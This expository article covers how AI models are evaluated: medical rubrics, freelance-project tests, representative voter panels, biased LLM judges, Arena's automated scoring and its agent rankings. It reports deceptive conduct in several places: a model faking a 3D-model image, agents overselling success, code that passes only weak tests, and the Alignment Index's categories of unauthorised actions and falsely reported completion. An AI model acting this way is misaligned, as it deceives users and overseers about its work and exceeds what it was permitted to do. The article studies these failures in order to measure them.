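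A rubric for responding to someone who describes chest pain might give 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for explaining what remains uncertain. Under HealthBench's scoring, an answer that never mentions emergency care could still earn half the points, because points for other criteria can make up for the omission. *ClinConsensus* is stricter and requires an answer to meet several conditions together.

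GPT-4.1 grades answers on the original HealthBench and agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That makes testing a new model cheap, but the physicians never see its answers, so they can't reward a good idea they hadn't thought of or object to a fault they hadn't foreseen.

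A harder version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. Its main score adjusts for length, which can influence automated grading (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Physicians who answered these cases with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 63.4 and Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.9. OpenAI built the test and ran both models on it.

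Oddly, physicians earn fewer than half the points on criteria written by other physicians. Their answers may leave out things that patients or colleagues need to know, or the rubrics may reward more thoroughness than doctors consider necessary in practice. Asking a third group of physicians which answer they would rather receive, without showing them the rubric, would help settle which explanation is right.

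### Would a client accept the work?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found rubrics unsuitable for the *Remote Labor Index*, a test of whole freelance projects. In early trials, a design could satisfy every item on a rubric and still fall short of professional standards. They therefore ask evaluators only whether a reasonable client would accept the result as the work ordered.

The test has 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Most are past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. On average a project took the original professional 28.9 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less. The researchers published 10 projects and keep the other 230 secret. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether the AI's is at least as good. The score is the share of projects in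 which it is.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The 2026 scores come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that the July models also had stronger supporting software. A second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other two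 models up to $50. US export controls interrupted the test, so Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, far more than GDPval's graders. Most of that agreement was easy to reach, because nearly all the early work was unacceptable. Evaluators who rejected 97 of every 100 projects at random would have agreed about 94% of the time. In a separate exercise, closer to an arena battle, evaluators judged which of two AI attempts was better, or called them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices, and favored opposite attempts 5.9% of the time.

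### A paid panel that matches the population

Lawyers and animators can't tell a developer what the general public likes. If an arena attracts mostly enthusiasts, another remedy is to recruit a representative sample of the public. Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research, has done this with a leaderboard called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models.

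Participants chose their own topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. They had to send at least three messages before judging which model had done better overall and on four qualities, such as reasoning and communication style. A program warned people who made little effort, and Prolific removed those who collected three warnings, less than 1.6% of the total.

HUMAINE extends the Bradley-Terry model in two ways. It predicts ties, and it lets the strength of a model depend on who is voting:

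$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

Here $\eta$ is A's advantage over B for one participant. It combines the difference between the models' general strengths with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. A larger $\nu$ means more ties. Petrova and colleagues then weight the adjustments by each group's share in the census.

Weighting a panel's votes to match the population can reverse a result. Suppose half the panel is under 35, but only 30% of the population is. If model A wins 60% of the younger people's votes and 45% of the older people's, it wins 52.5% of the panel's votes. After weighting, it wins 49.5%, so model B wins.

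Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth.

Gemini 2.5 Pro won overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Fradkin and colleagues' simulated arena voters also favoured it on average, so a representative panel may well agree with the crowd about first place.

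A panel improves the choice of voters but doesn't make them better judges of facts. When asked which model was more trustworthy, ethical and safe, participants called a tie 65% of the time, probably because few conversations tested those qualities. The weights also can't correct for differences the researchers didn't record, such as education, or for whatever distinguishes people who sign up for paid studies. A participant who has to come up with a topic to earn a fee may also care less about the answer than an arena visitor with a real problem. By early 2026, HUMAINE had grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026).

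### What expert judgment costs

| | Who judges | Time per judgment | Agreement between judges | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Usually whoever wrote the prompt | Up to the voter | One vote per battle | Anything visitors ask |
| HUMAINE | Paid members of the public | About 15 minutes, including the chat | One person per chat | Topics participants choose |
| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation | 109 minutes | 71% | 220 tasks |
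| Remote Labor Index | Trained evaluators and specialists | 11 minutes for pass or fail, 17 for a pair | 94% for pass or fail, 57% for a pair | 240 projects |
| HealthBench | A program, using physicians' rubrics | No physician time for a new model | Program matches physicians about as well as they match each other | 5,000 conversations |

HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, so a 15-minute comparison cost about £2.25. Its roughly 24,000 comparisons would have cost about £54,000, before fees and the price of running the models.

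GDPval is far more expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues put an average review at 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages. At that rate, nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000 for every new model. The hours may be lower in practice, since 109 minutes is the average for a grader's first look at a task, but the hourly cost would be higher because people with 14 years' experience earn more than the median. Judging one agent on the Remote Labor Index takes only about 137 hours.

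Collecting as many GDPval reviews as Arena's text leaderboard gets votes in a day, about 12,600, would cost over $1 million. Fewer expert judgments would be enough because each carries more information, but this advantage seems small on ordinary chat prompts. The graduate students favored GPT-4 Turbo by wider margins than the crowd did, so it would take fewer of their judgments to separate two models. By that measure, each of their judgments was worth between 1.4 and 2.2 crowd votes. That is a small gain for several minutes of fact-checking per judgment, given that visitors vote for free.

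Expert judges are far more useful on work that the crowd never sees. They needed only about 240 freelance projects to separate Claude Fable 5.2 from Claude Opus 5.5, which arena voters had rated almost level. The harder tasks probably contributed as much to this result as the judges did. Arena tries to get some of this benefit in its Expert category by selecting demanding prompts, but it still relies on visitors whose qualifications nobody has checked.

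A high price also limits what expert evaluations cover. GDPval's graded set has five tasks per occupation, and each spells out what the professional wants. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI gave it shorter requests that left more for it to work out. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring and other jobs that involve talking with the client, whereas arena visitors can send the model follow-up messages.

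### Can experts judge work better than their own?

Expert grading could fail for the most useful models, because a judge who knows less than the model may mark a correct answer wrong or fail to see why one excellent answer is better than another. Physicians' own answers score well below the best models' on HealthBench Professional, and professionals rate GPT-5.5's work at least as good as a colleague's in most GDPval comparisons.

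But checking is often easier than doing. A mathematician can follow a proof they couldn't have found, and an architect can spot a staircase that leads nowhere in a building they couldn't have designed. Published times offer some support for this. GDPval tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review, about a quarter as long. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators spent 11.4 minutes reviewing projects that had taken an average of 28.9 hours to complete, less than 1% of the time.

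But a quick verdict may be wrong. The first agents on the Remote Labor Index often failed in ways that anyone could see. About 36% of their work was incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Failures included an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues had also excluded work that is slow or awkward to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, which takes time to show results. More convincing failures take longer to find. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and evaluators could detect the deception only by opening the model file and inspecting its geometry.

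Some errors are as hard to find as they are to avoid. A doctor has to think of a rare disease to notice that an answer has overlooked it, whereas checking whether a recommended dose is safe takes a minute. Rubrics help a little with such omissions, because the physician who writes one can take time and consult references before seeing any model's answer.

For long projects, experts had not reached this limit by late 2026. Evaluators still rejected 59% of the projects by Claude Fable 5.2, the highest scorer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The limit is closer for short, self-contained questions like those in HealthBench, where models already outperform the people who would judge them.

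Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, because OpenAI can replace the human's work with a strong model's and keep comparing. Graders would then have to choose between two pieces of work that might both be better than their own. If the models were close, the test would also need as many comparisons as an arena does. Detecting a 10-point lead would take about 4,600 comparisons and cost nearly $400,000. Mazeika and colleagues expect their evaluators to agree less as AI work becomes more complex. They suggest using more experienced people and giving them more time, which would make each judgment even more expensive.

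## Could automated graders replace the voters?

A professional's review of one GDPval task costs about $86, while a language model can grade a short answer for a few cents. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers on five qualities each, and estimated that human graders would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At such prices, an arena could spend an afternoon running the thousands of extra comparisons needed to separate two close models. The value of those comparisons would depend on how the grading model judges answers.

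### Four kinds of grader

An LLM judge is a general language model that receives a prompt, two answers and an instruction to pick the better one. It usually replies with a single letter. The model also computes a probability for each letter, so researchers can record that it gave A a 70% probability, not just that it chose A. Many judges favour the answer in a particular position, so careful researchers ask twice, swapping the answers the second time.

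A reward model gives each answer a numerical score. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, adjusting it until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The difference between two scores predicts a vote through the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to single answers instead of whole models. If one letter to the landlord scores 2.3 and the other 1.8, the formula predicts that 62% of people will prefer the first.

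In rubric grading, which HealthBench uses, a language model checks each answer against experts' written criteria.

For software, the grader can run the code. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, a solution passes if it produces the right outputs, regardless of how the code looks.

ArenaHard, the set of 500 arena prompts that Singh and colleagues used in their training experiment, was an early attempt to rank models as an arena does, but with an LLM judge. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* describes the original method, in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a fixed version of GPT-4 and rated the comparison on a five-level scale. A fixed opponent becomes too weak as models improve. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, already averaged 0.79 out of a possible 1. The questions were also fixed, so developers could train on them.

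### Arena's AutoEval

On 30 July 2026, Arena began publishing automated scores for newly released models. Votes take days to accumulate, but the automated system can rank a new model in under an hour. Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

The grader is a reward model that Arena trained on millions of its own battles. To score a new model, Arena takes four steps:

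1. It draws a sample of real prompts and answers from recent battles.
2. It keeps one of the two answers to each prompt and has the new model write a replacement for the other.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena turns the difference into a probability. A probability of 62% counts as 62% of a win.
4. Arena adds these automated votes to the human votes for other models and calculates the scores in the usual way.

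AutoEval therefore keeps one of an arena's main strengths, its supply of new prompts, which ArenaHard lacks. Arena can also choose the prompts, for example to quickly test a new model on legal questions.

Arena reports that its reward model predicts people's choices 8% to 10% more accurately than general LLM judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena also found that these judges struggle when two strong answers have different merits. But a program that predicted votes perfectly would copy voters' mistakes, such as sometimes preferring wrong answers in Jung and colleagues' maths battles.

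To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every new model released after that date. The rank correlation between these scores and the live scores from people's votes was above 0.98, and most automated scores fell well within the live scores' margins of error. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval agreed with the live scores on which model was better over 90% of the time when those scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15.

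This is a demanding test because the reward model was not trained on answers from any of these models. AutoEval can show on launch day whether a new model belongs near the top or in the middle of the table, almost as reliably as votes.

### What a correlation of 0.98 leaves open

A rank correlation compares two rankings of the same models. If $d$ is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, and there are $n$ models, then

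$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

An automated ranking of 40 models could reverse the order of the top eight, place the other 32 correctly, and still have a Spearman correlation of 0.984 with the correct ranking. With so many models, most of the correlation comes from telling good models from mediocre ones, which is easy. Auto-Arena, an earlier system in which language models competed and judged one another, matched Chatbot Arena's ranking with a correlation of 94.5% on 13 models. The MMLU exam, which doesn't measure taste, reached 90.1%.

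Arena's accuracy figures are more informative than the correlation, but they also provide little evidence about the leading models. In early September, the top ten text models were all within 15 points of one another, so the perfect record for gaps above 15 points applied to none of the 45 pairs among them. The figure of over 90% may overstate accuracy for gaps of 10 to 15 points. If it covers every pair more than 10 points apart, most of those pairs were probably easy to rank, and all the mistakes were among pairs 10 to 15 points apart. Arena's announcement gives no separate result for the leading models.

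Arena points out that human votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other either. That is true on any given day, but the random error in votes shrinks as more people vote, while a reward model's systematic errors stay the same however many comparisons it judges. An error that gave a model one percentage point too many wins would raise its score by about 7 Arena points, which was Gemini 4 Carbon's entire lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November.

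Arena suggests using AutoEval to narrow down a large pool of models before testing the most promising ones with people. This makes sense for a developer, but it also makes it much easier to search for whatever voters like. A developer able to test 27 variants with votes could screen hundreds with AutoEval, and part of the winner's score would probably come from the reward model's errors.

### Do LLM judges favour their own answers?

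An LLM judge may also be one of the competitors. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges pick their own responses 70% more often than people pick them. At that rate, a model that wins 40% of its battles with human voters would win 68% if it were the judge.

A gap between judges and voters could have causes other than self-preference. A judge might favour a certain style no matter who wrote the answer, or be bad at spotting mistakes. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise their own writing, and that models trained to recognise it better also favoured it more. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to see whether judges that preferred their own answers were right to do so.

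A judge may pick its own wrong answer out of confusion rather than self-preference. If it couldn't solve a maths problem, it may not recognise a correct solution either. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by repeating experiments from four earlier studies with an extra control. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly bad one from another model, measured again, and counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

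| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU exam questions | 65% | 42% | +23 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-ended requests | 22% | 10% | +12 | 873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths | 31% | 36% | −5 | 144 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 | 59 |

GPT-4 seemed biased toward its own summaries because it chose its own worse summary about half the time, but the researchers' control showed that it chose other models' worse summaries even more often. Over 37,448 comparisons, the judges' general unreliability accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have measured, and only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

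The remaining bias could still change a ranking. Against an equally good opponent, about half of Qwen2.5-32B's answers would be the worse of the two. If Qwen judged all its own battles, a bias of 12 percentage points on those answers would raise its win rate by about 6 percentage points, or roughly 42 Arena points. In November, only 26 points separated first from tenth place on the text leaderboard. Self-preference also persisted more on open-ended requests, which make up much of an arena's traffic, than on maths. Asking the judges to reason step by step before voting didn't reliably reduce it.

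The judges in that study are old by the standards of late 2026, and studies of newer ones disagree. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as equally good. They counted a vote only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders. They measured bias as the rate at which a judge chose its own answer minus a baseline, the rate at which it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of the 17 judges with a significant bias, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. One weakness of the design is that language models decided which answers were equally good. Human experts who sorted a set of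 deliberately close cases agreed with the models' classification 79.8% of the time.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) covers ten judges, most of them newer still. GPT-5.5 gave its own answers an average of 5.78 and other models' answers 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and others' 4.35. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also reports no sign that judges favoured their own model family, though it tested answers from only three models.

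On medical questions, by contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. The effect was largest for two GPT models, whose answers came second and fourth overall. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B also inflated its own scores but won only 30.2% of its comparisons, because its answers were too far behind. The bias therefore distorts rankings most near the top, where a small boost is enough to change the order. Because the size and even the direction of the bias vary so much between judges, models shouldn't grade their own answers when they are being ranked.

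### Related models and familiar formats

Even when a model is excluded from judging itself, it may favour models trained on its answers, which pick up some of its habits. Developers often train new models this way. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where the judge and the model that wrote the training answers were the same model, where one descended from the other, and where they belonged to the same family. Judges favoured the models trained on those answers in experiments with several models and benchmarks.

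*Preference Leakage* reports that the bias was stronger for smaller student models and hardest to detect on subjective questions. An outsider can see when GPT-5 is judging its own answers, but usually can't see which models' answers a developer used as training data. Arena's reward model is not a competitor, so it can't favour its own answers, but it could still favour models related to the language model Arena built it from.

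Judges also react to an answer's appearance. In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges that warned of their taste for long answers, good grammar and neat formatting, as Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reported. A Microsoft and Yonsei University study published the following month measured how often a new presentation changes the verdict. The researchers drew on 1,830 clear mismatches between people's judgments and models', then rewrote answers to add one feature at a time. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) gives the average results:

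| Feature added to the answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reversed its verdict in 39.4% of the list rewrites. In a separate test, it reversed its verdict in 36.6% of cases when the length changed. These rates may be higher than in ordinary comparisons, because the study started from cases in which people and judges disagreed.

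Human voters and LLM judges both favor long answers and lists, so replacing voters with LLM judges may strengthen a bias that arenas already have. Asking one judge a thousand times repeats the same bias, without the variety of tastes found in a crowd. A panel of different judges helps if their biases differ, but models that all favor lists will still overrate them.

Two remedies reduce these biases without retraining the judge, though most of the bias remains. The Microsoft and Yonsei team corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by presentation, using a regression similar to style control. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average.

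### Correcting a judge with a few votes

If people vote on a small random sample of the battles that the judge has graded, the sample shows how far off the judge is. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, worked out how to combine many automated verdicts with a few human ones. (Angelopoulos is Arena's chief executive.) In the simplest case, estimating how often model A beats model B, their formula comes to

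$$\text{estimate} = H_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,(J_{\text{large}} - J_{\text{small}})$$

$H_{\text{small}}$ is A's share of the human votes in the small sample. $J_{\text{small}}$ is A's share of the judge's verdicts on the same battles, and $J_{\text{large}}$ is A's share of the judge's verdicts on a large set that only the judge has graded. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the judge's verdicts count.

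Suppose the judge grades 10,000 battles and picks A in 62% of them. People and the judge both grade another 500, and people pick A in 270 (54%) while the judge picks A in 300 (60%). They agree on 360 of the 500. The judge evidently overrates A by about 6 percentage points. But it also picked A less often in the small sample than in the large one, which suggests that the 500 battles were slightly less favorable to A than usual. The formula therefore raises the human result slightly.

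| Method | A's estimated share | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 battles | 62% | ±1.0 points |
| People alone, 500 battles | 54% | ±4.4 |
| Both, with λ = 1 | 56% | ±4.7 |
| Both, with the best λ (0.42) | 54.8% | ±4.0 |

The judge alone gives the most precise estimate, but that estimate is wrong. With full weight on the judge, the combined estimate is noisier than the votes alone, because the judge and the voters disagree so often about individual battles. With the best weight, the margin of error falls from 4.4 points to 4.0. The 500 votes and the judge together are then as precise as about 610 votes alone, a gain of 22%.

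Boyeau and colleagues got similar gains with real data. They took about 16,000 Chatbot Arena battles among 20 models, used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and treated all but a few of the human votes as unknown. The correction helped as much as collecting 20% to 25% more human votes, and up to 35% more with other judges. If a judge's verdicts are uncorrelated with people's, the best weight for them is zero and the formula uses only the human votes.

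Collecting more automated verdicts can't raise these gains much, because the judge's ability to predict individual votes limits them. In the example, a million verdicts would increase the gain only from the equivalent of 22% more votes to 23%. Two people agreed 81% to 82% of the time in the MT-bench study. Even a judge that agreed with voters that often would add the equivalent of only about 60% to 70% more votes when two models are evenly matched.

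The correction also works only if the human sample resembles the battles being corrected. Votes from English-speaking enthusiasts can't show how biased a judge is on recipes written in Hungarian. Nobody has voted on a newly released model, so AutoEval's first score for it rests entirely on the untested assumption that the reward model is no more biased on the new model's answers than on those it was trained on.

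### Why an imitator keeps needing votes

A reward model learns what people liked in the past, but tastes change. Suppose voters enjoy cheerful answers full of emoji in April and are tired of them by October. A reward model trained in April would keep rewarding emoji, and no one could detect the change from its verdicts alone. Arena itself calls preferences "a moving target" and trains on both old votes, which are plentiful, and recent ones, which show how tastes are changing. The earlier finding that voters became much quicker to reject both answers suggests that this concern is justified, although voters in 2024 still preferred the same models.

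New models cause a similar problem. As obvious failures become rarer, voters decide battles on smaller differences, which a reward model trained on crude mistakes may miss. A new model might also do something its predecessors didn't, such as asking a good question before it answers. The reward model would have few votes showing whether people like that.

Arena's test covered models released between the end of April and AutoEval's launch at the end of July. It is good evidence that a reward model can go a few months without new votes, but it can't show how well the model would work after two years. Developers would also have spent those two years learning what it rewards, and without new votes it could keep rewarding a trick that voters had grown tired of.

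AutoEval depends on Arena's visitors in two other ways. It uses their prompts, and their votes set the scores of the older models it compares with the new one. If people stopped visiting Arena, AutoEval would soon be relying on old prompts and old preferences to evaluate new models.

Arena would need far fewer votes per model if it let the reward model handle most comparisons and asked people to vote mainly on a random sample, on new kinds of prompts and on the closest contests. It would still need votes from a wide range of people. Few other organisations could do the same, because Arena keeps most of its votes private.

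### Graders that check the work

An automated grader can test whether a web page's buttons work without predicting what people will like. In November 2026, Arena described a method called Interaction-as-a-Judge, in which AI agents open an application and use it as a person would. Arena then trained a model with the results of these trials as its only reward, and the model gained 50 Arena points, enough to win 57% of battles against its earlier version. People apparently prefer applications that work, so training with this grader raised the model's score without using their votes.

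Arena's factuality audit is similar, since it looks claims up instead of predicting whether voters will believe them. These graders also become outdated, but for different reasons:

| Grader | What makes it outdated | How its owner can update it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | New tastes, new kinds of answers and requests | Collect new votes |
| LLM judge | Answers too good for it to assess | Use a stronger model and check it against people |
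| Rubric | New professional standards, good ideas its author missed | Have experts revise it |
| Fact-checker | Changes in the facts | Look them up again |
| Running code | Changes in the software it must work with | Rewrite the tests |

Automated graders that check answers still need people, but they don't need a constant supply of votes. Someone has to write the tests for a program, and a model can pass a weak test with code that works only for that test. Someone also has to decide which sources to trust when checking facts. Once people have done this work, the grader can apply the same standard to every model, and its results for a sum or a broken link won't change as tastes change.

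Automated checks can't cover everything people care about. A working web page can still be ugly or confusing. Arena says that grading code properly means considering its correctness, its technical quality, how the result looks and how it is to use. An agent can find a broken button, but combining these qualities into a grade also requires a measure of how much a broken button matters to people compared with an ugly page. Arena learns that from people's votes.

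## Could records of real use replace votes?

People who use an AI system for real work show what they think of it by thanking it, correcting it, complaining, asking for more or giving up. An evaluator who records these reactions can follow a job from start to finish without asking anyone to choose between two answers.

### Why long tasks don't suit battles

An agent works through a task in many steps, running commands, searching the web and writing files. In one session that Arena described in June 2026, a user and an agent spent 162 turns reworking the autopilot of a simulated underwater vehicle, and the agent used its tools 494 times.

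To turn this into an arena battle, the user would have had to steer two agents at once. After a few turns, the agents' autopilots would have had different faults, so no single message could have corrected both. The user would then have had to test both finished programs and sum up hundreds of steps in one vote. That vote wouldn't show whether the losing agent had planned badly or had only broken something near the end.

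Two agents also cost more to run than one. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a ranking dated 22 November, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting cost a median of $33.11 and took a median of one hour per coding task.

### How Agent Arena works

On 4 June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard that ranks agents without pairwise votes. It assigns each new session to a randomly chosen model, which normally stays until the end (Arena, 2026). Users don't learn the model's name, even after giving feedback.

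Arena (2026) began with five signals, which are things it can measure in the record of a session. One of them involves bash, a program that carries out typed commands. By late November, Arena had changed most of the five:

| Signal in June | What it measured | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | Same measure, now called Task Completion |
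| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user praised the work more often than they complained | No change |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | Covers every turn that Arena can judge |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to recover from a failed one | Counts failures per command, now called Bash Reliability |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist | No longer part of the score |

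Visitors still choose the tasks, as they do in battles. In one week before the launch, they submitted 160,480, of which 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research and 6.8% just chat.

Random assignment makes comparisons between models fair. When people choose their own model, they may give the hardest jobs to the strongest one, which could then fail more often than a weak model doing easy work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of the real coding sessions it examined. But each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions, so we can't reliably tell from these records which model oversells most.

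#### From reactions to a score

For each signal, Arena estimates a treatment effect, a term familiar from medical trials. It is the difference between how sessions go with one particular model and how they go with an average model:

$$\hat\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i} - \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$T_i$ is the model that handled session $i$, $Y_i$ is the outcome (for example, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure), and $w_i$ is a weight. The formula is the weighted average outcome for model $t$ minus the weighted average for all sessions.

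Suppose Arena assigns models A and B equally often, and A succeeds in 62% of its sessions and B in 58%. The average is 60%, so A's effect is +2 percentage points and B's is −2.

The weights matter when Arena assigns some models more often than others. If A got 80% of the sessions, the plain average would be 61.2%, and the effects would come out at +0.8 and −3.2, although neither model had changed. Arena corrects for this with

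$$w_i = \frac{q(T_i)}{p_i(T_i)}$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that Arena would pick that model for session $i$, and $q$ is the chance it would have if every model were equally likely. Each of A's sessions then has a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each of B's has a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The average returns to 60% and the effects to +2 and −2. Arena also gives recent sessions extra weight, because the tasks and the competing models change.

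Arena calculates these effects separately for each signal and averages them with equal weight. Users who become harder to please, as Chatbot Arena's voters did in 2023 and 2024, will approve of every model's work less often. Since the same users work with all the models in the same weeks, this should mostly cancel out.

A four-point gap like the one between A and B just exceeds the 95% margin of error after about 1,150 sessions with each model, and a one-point gap does after about 18,400. By 13 August, Arena (2026) had nearly 1.8 million sessions for 49 models, an average of about 37,000 each. But a session counts towards confirmed success only if the user clicks a button. If one user in ten clicked it, the margin of error on the difference between two models with an average number of sessions would be about 2.2 points.

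The top scores in this ranking were also close. In August, Claude Opus 5 on its "high" setting led with a combined effect of +12.19%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with +12.01% and Opus 5 on its "max" setting with +11.95%. Their costs differed much more, at $1.78, $2.18 and $3.31 per task.

### What Arena changed in the autumn

The original Steerability score counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent, a flaw that Arena acknowledged on 30 September. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit. Suppose agent A needs correcting on 20 of 100 turns and fixes 16 of those mistakes, while agent B needs correcting on 5 turns and fixes 3. Under the old method, A would score 80% and B 60%, even though B caused its user far less trouble. The new score also counts the 95 turns that B got right the first time.

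On 12 October, Arena fixed a similar problem with its bash score. The old score ignored sessions in which nothing went wrong, and its simple rules sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure. An LLM judge now decides whether a command failed because of the agent's mistake. Arena reported that the change shifted many models' scores.

According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Arena's announcements, the main update came on 18 November. The overall ranking became the Agent Arena Index, which by then covered more than 10.9 million sessions. Arena added six narrower indexes: Agentic Work, Coding, Chat, Task Outcomes, Tool Use and Steering. It dropped Tool Hallucination because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist.

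Arena also tied the scores to a set of established models. Until then, it had measured each model against the current average, so a model could lose points just because stronger competitors arrived. GPT-5.5 on its "high" setting fell 3 points, from +10.7% in June to +7.7% in August, while ordinary GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each fell only 1.2 points. If a rising average were the only cause, all three would have lost the same amount, so changes in the tasks, changes in the way the models ran, or chance must also have contributed.

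The new scores run from roughly 1,000 to 1,500 and look much like Arena scores from battles, but they come from treatment effects instead of the Bradley-Terry model. A 100-point lead on the Coding Index therefore doesn't mean that a model would win 64% of battles.

### The Alignment Index

An agent can please its user and still do something it shouldn't. On 8 October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. It covers three kinds of failure:

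- Unauthorised action means going beyond what the user asked for or allowed, such as deleting files without permission.
- False attribution means claiming that the user said or chose something when they didn't.
- Deceptive completion means presenting unfinished work as finished, or claiming to have run checks that never happened.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones.

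At first, Arena relied on users' objections to find failures. Since 17 November, LLM judges from several developers have read each sampled session in full, including the agent's commands and their results. Arena now counts a failure only if most of the judges agree. The judges follow written principles for unclear cases. If a user asks whether a newsletter is scheduled yet and the agent schedules it, the agent has acted without authorisation, because a question about a task is not permission to do it. If a user asks for slides that include everything in their notes and the agent covers seven of the eight points without mentioning the omission, it has committed deceptive completion.

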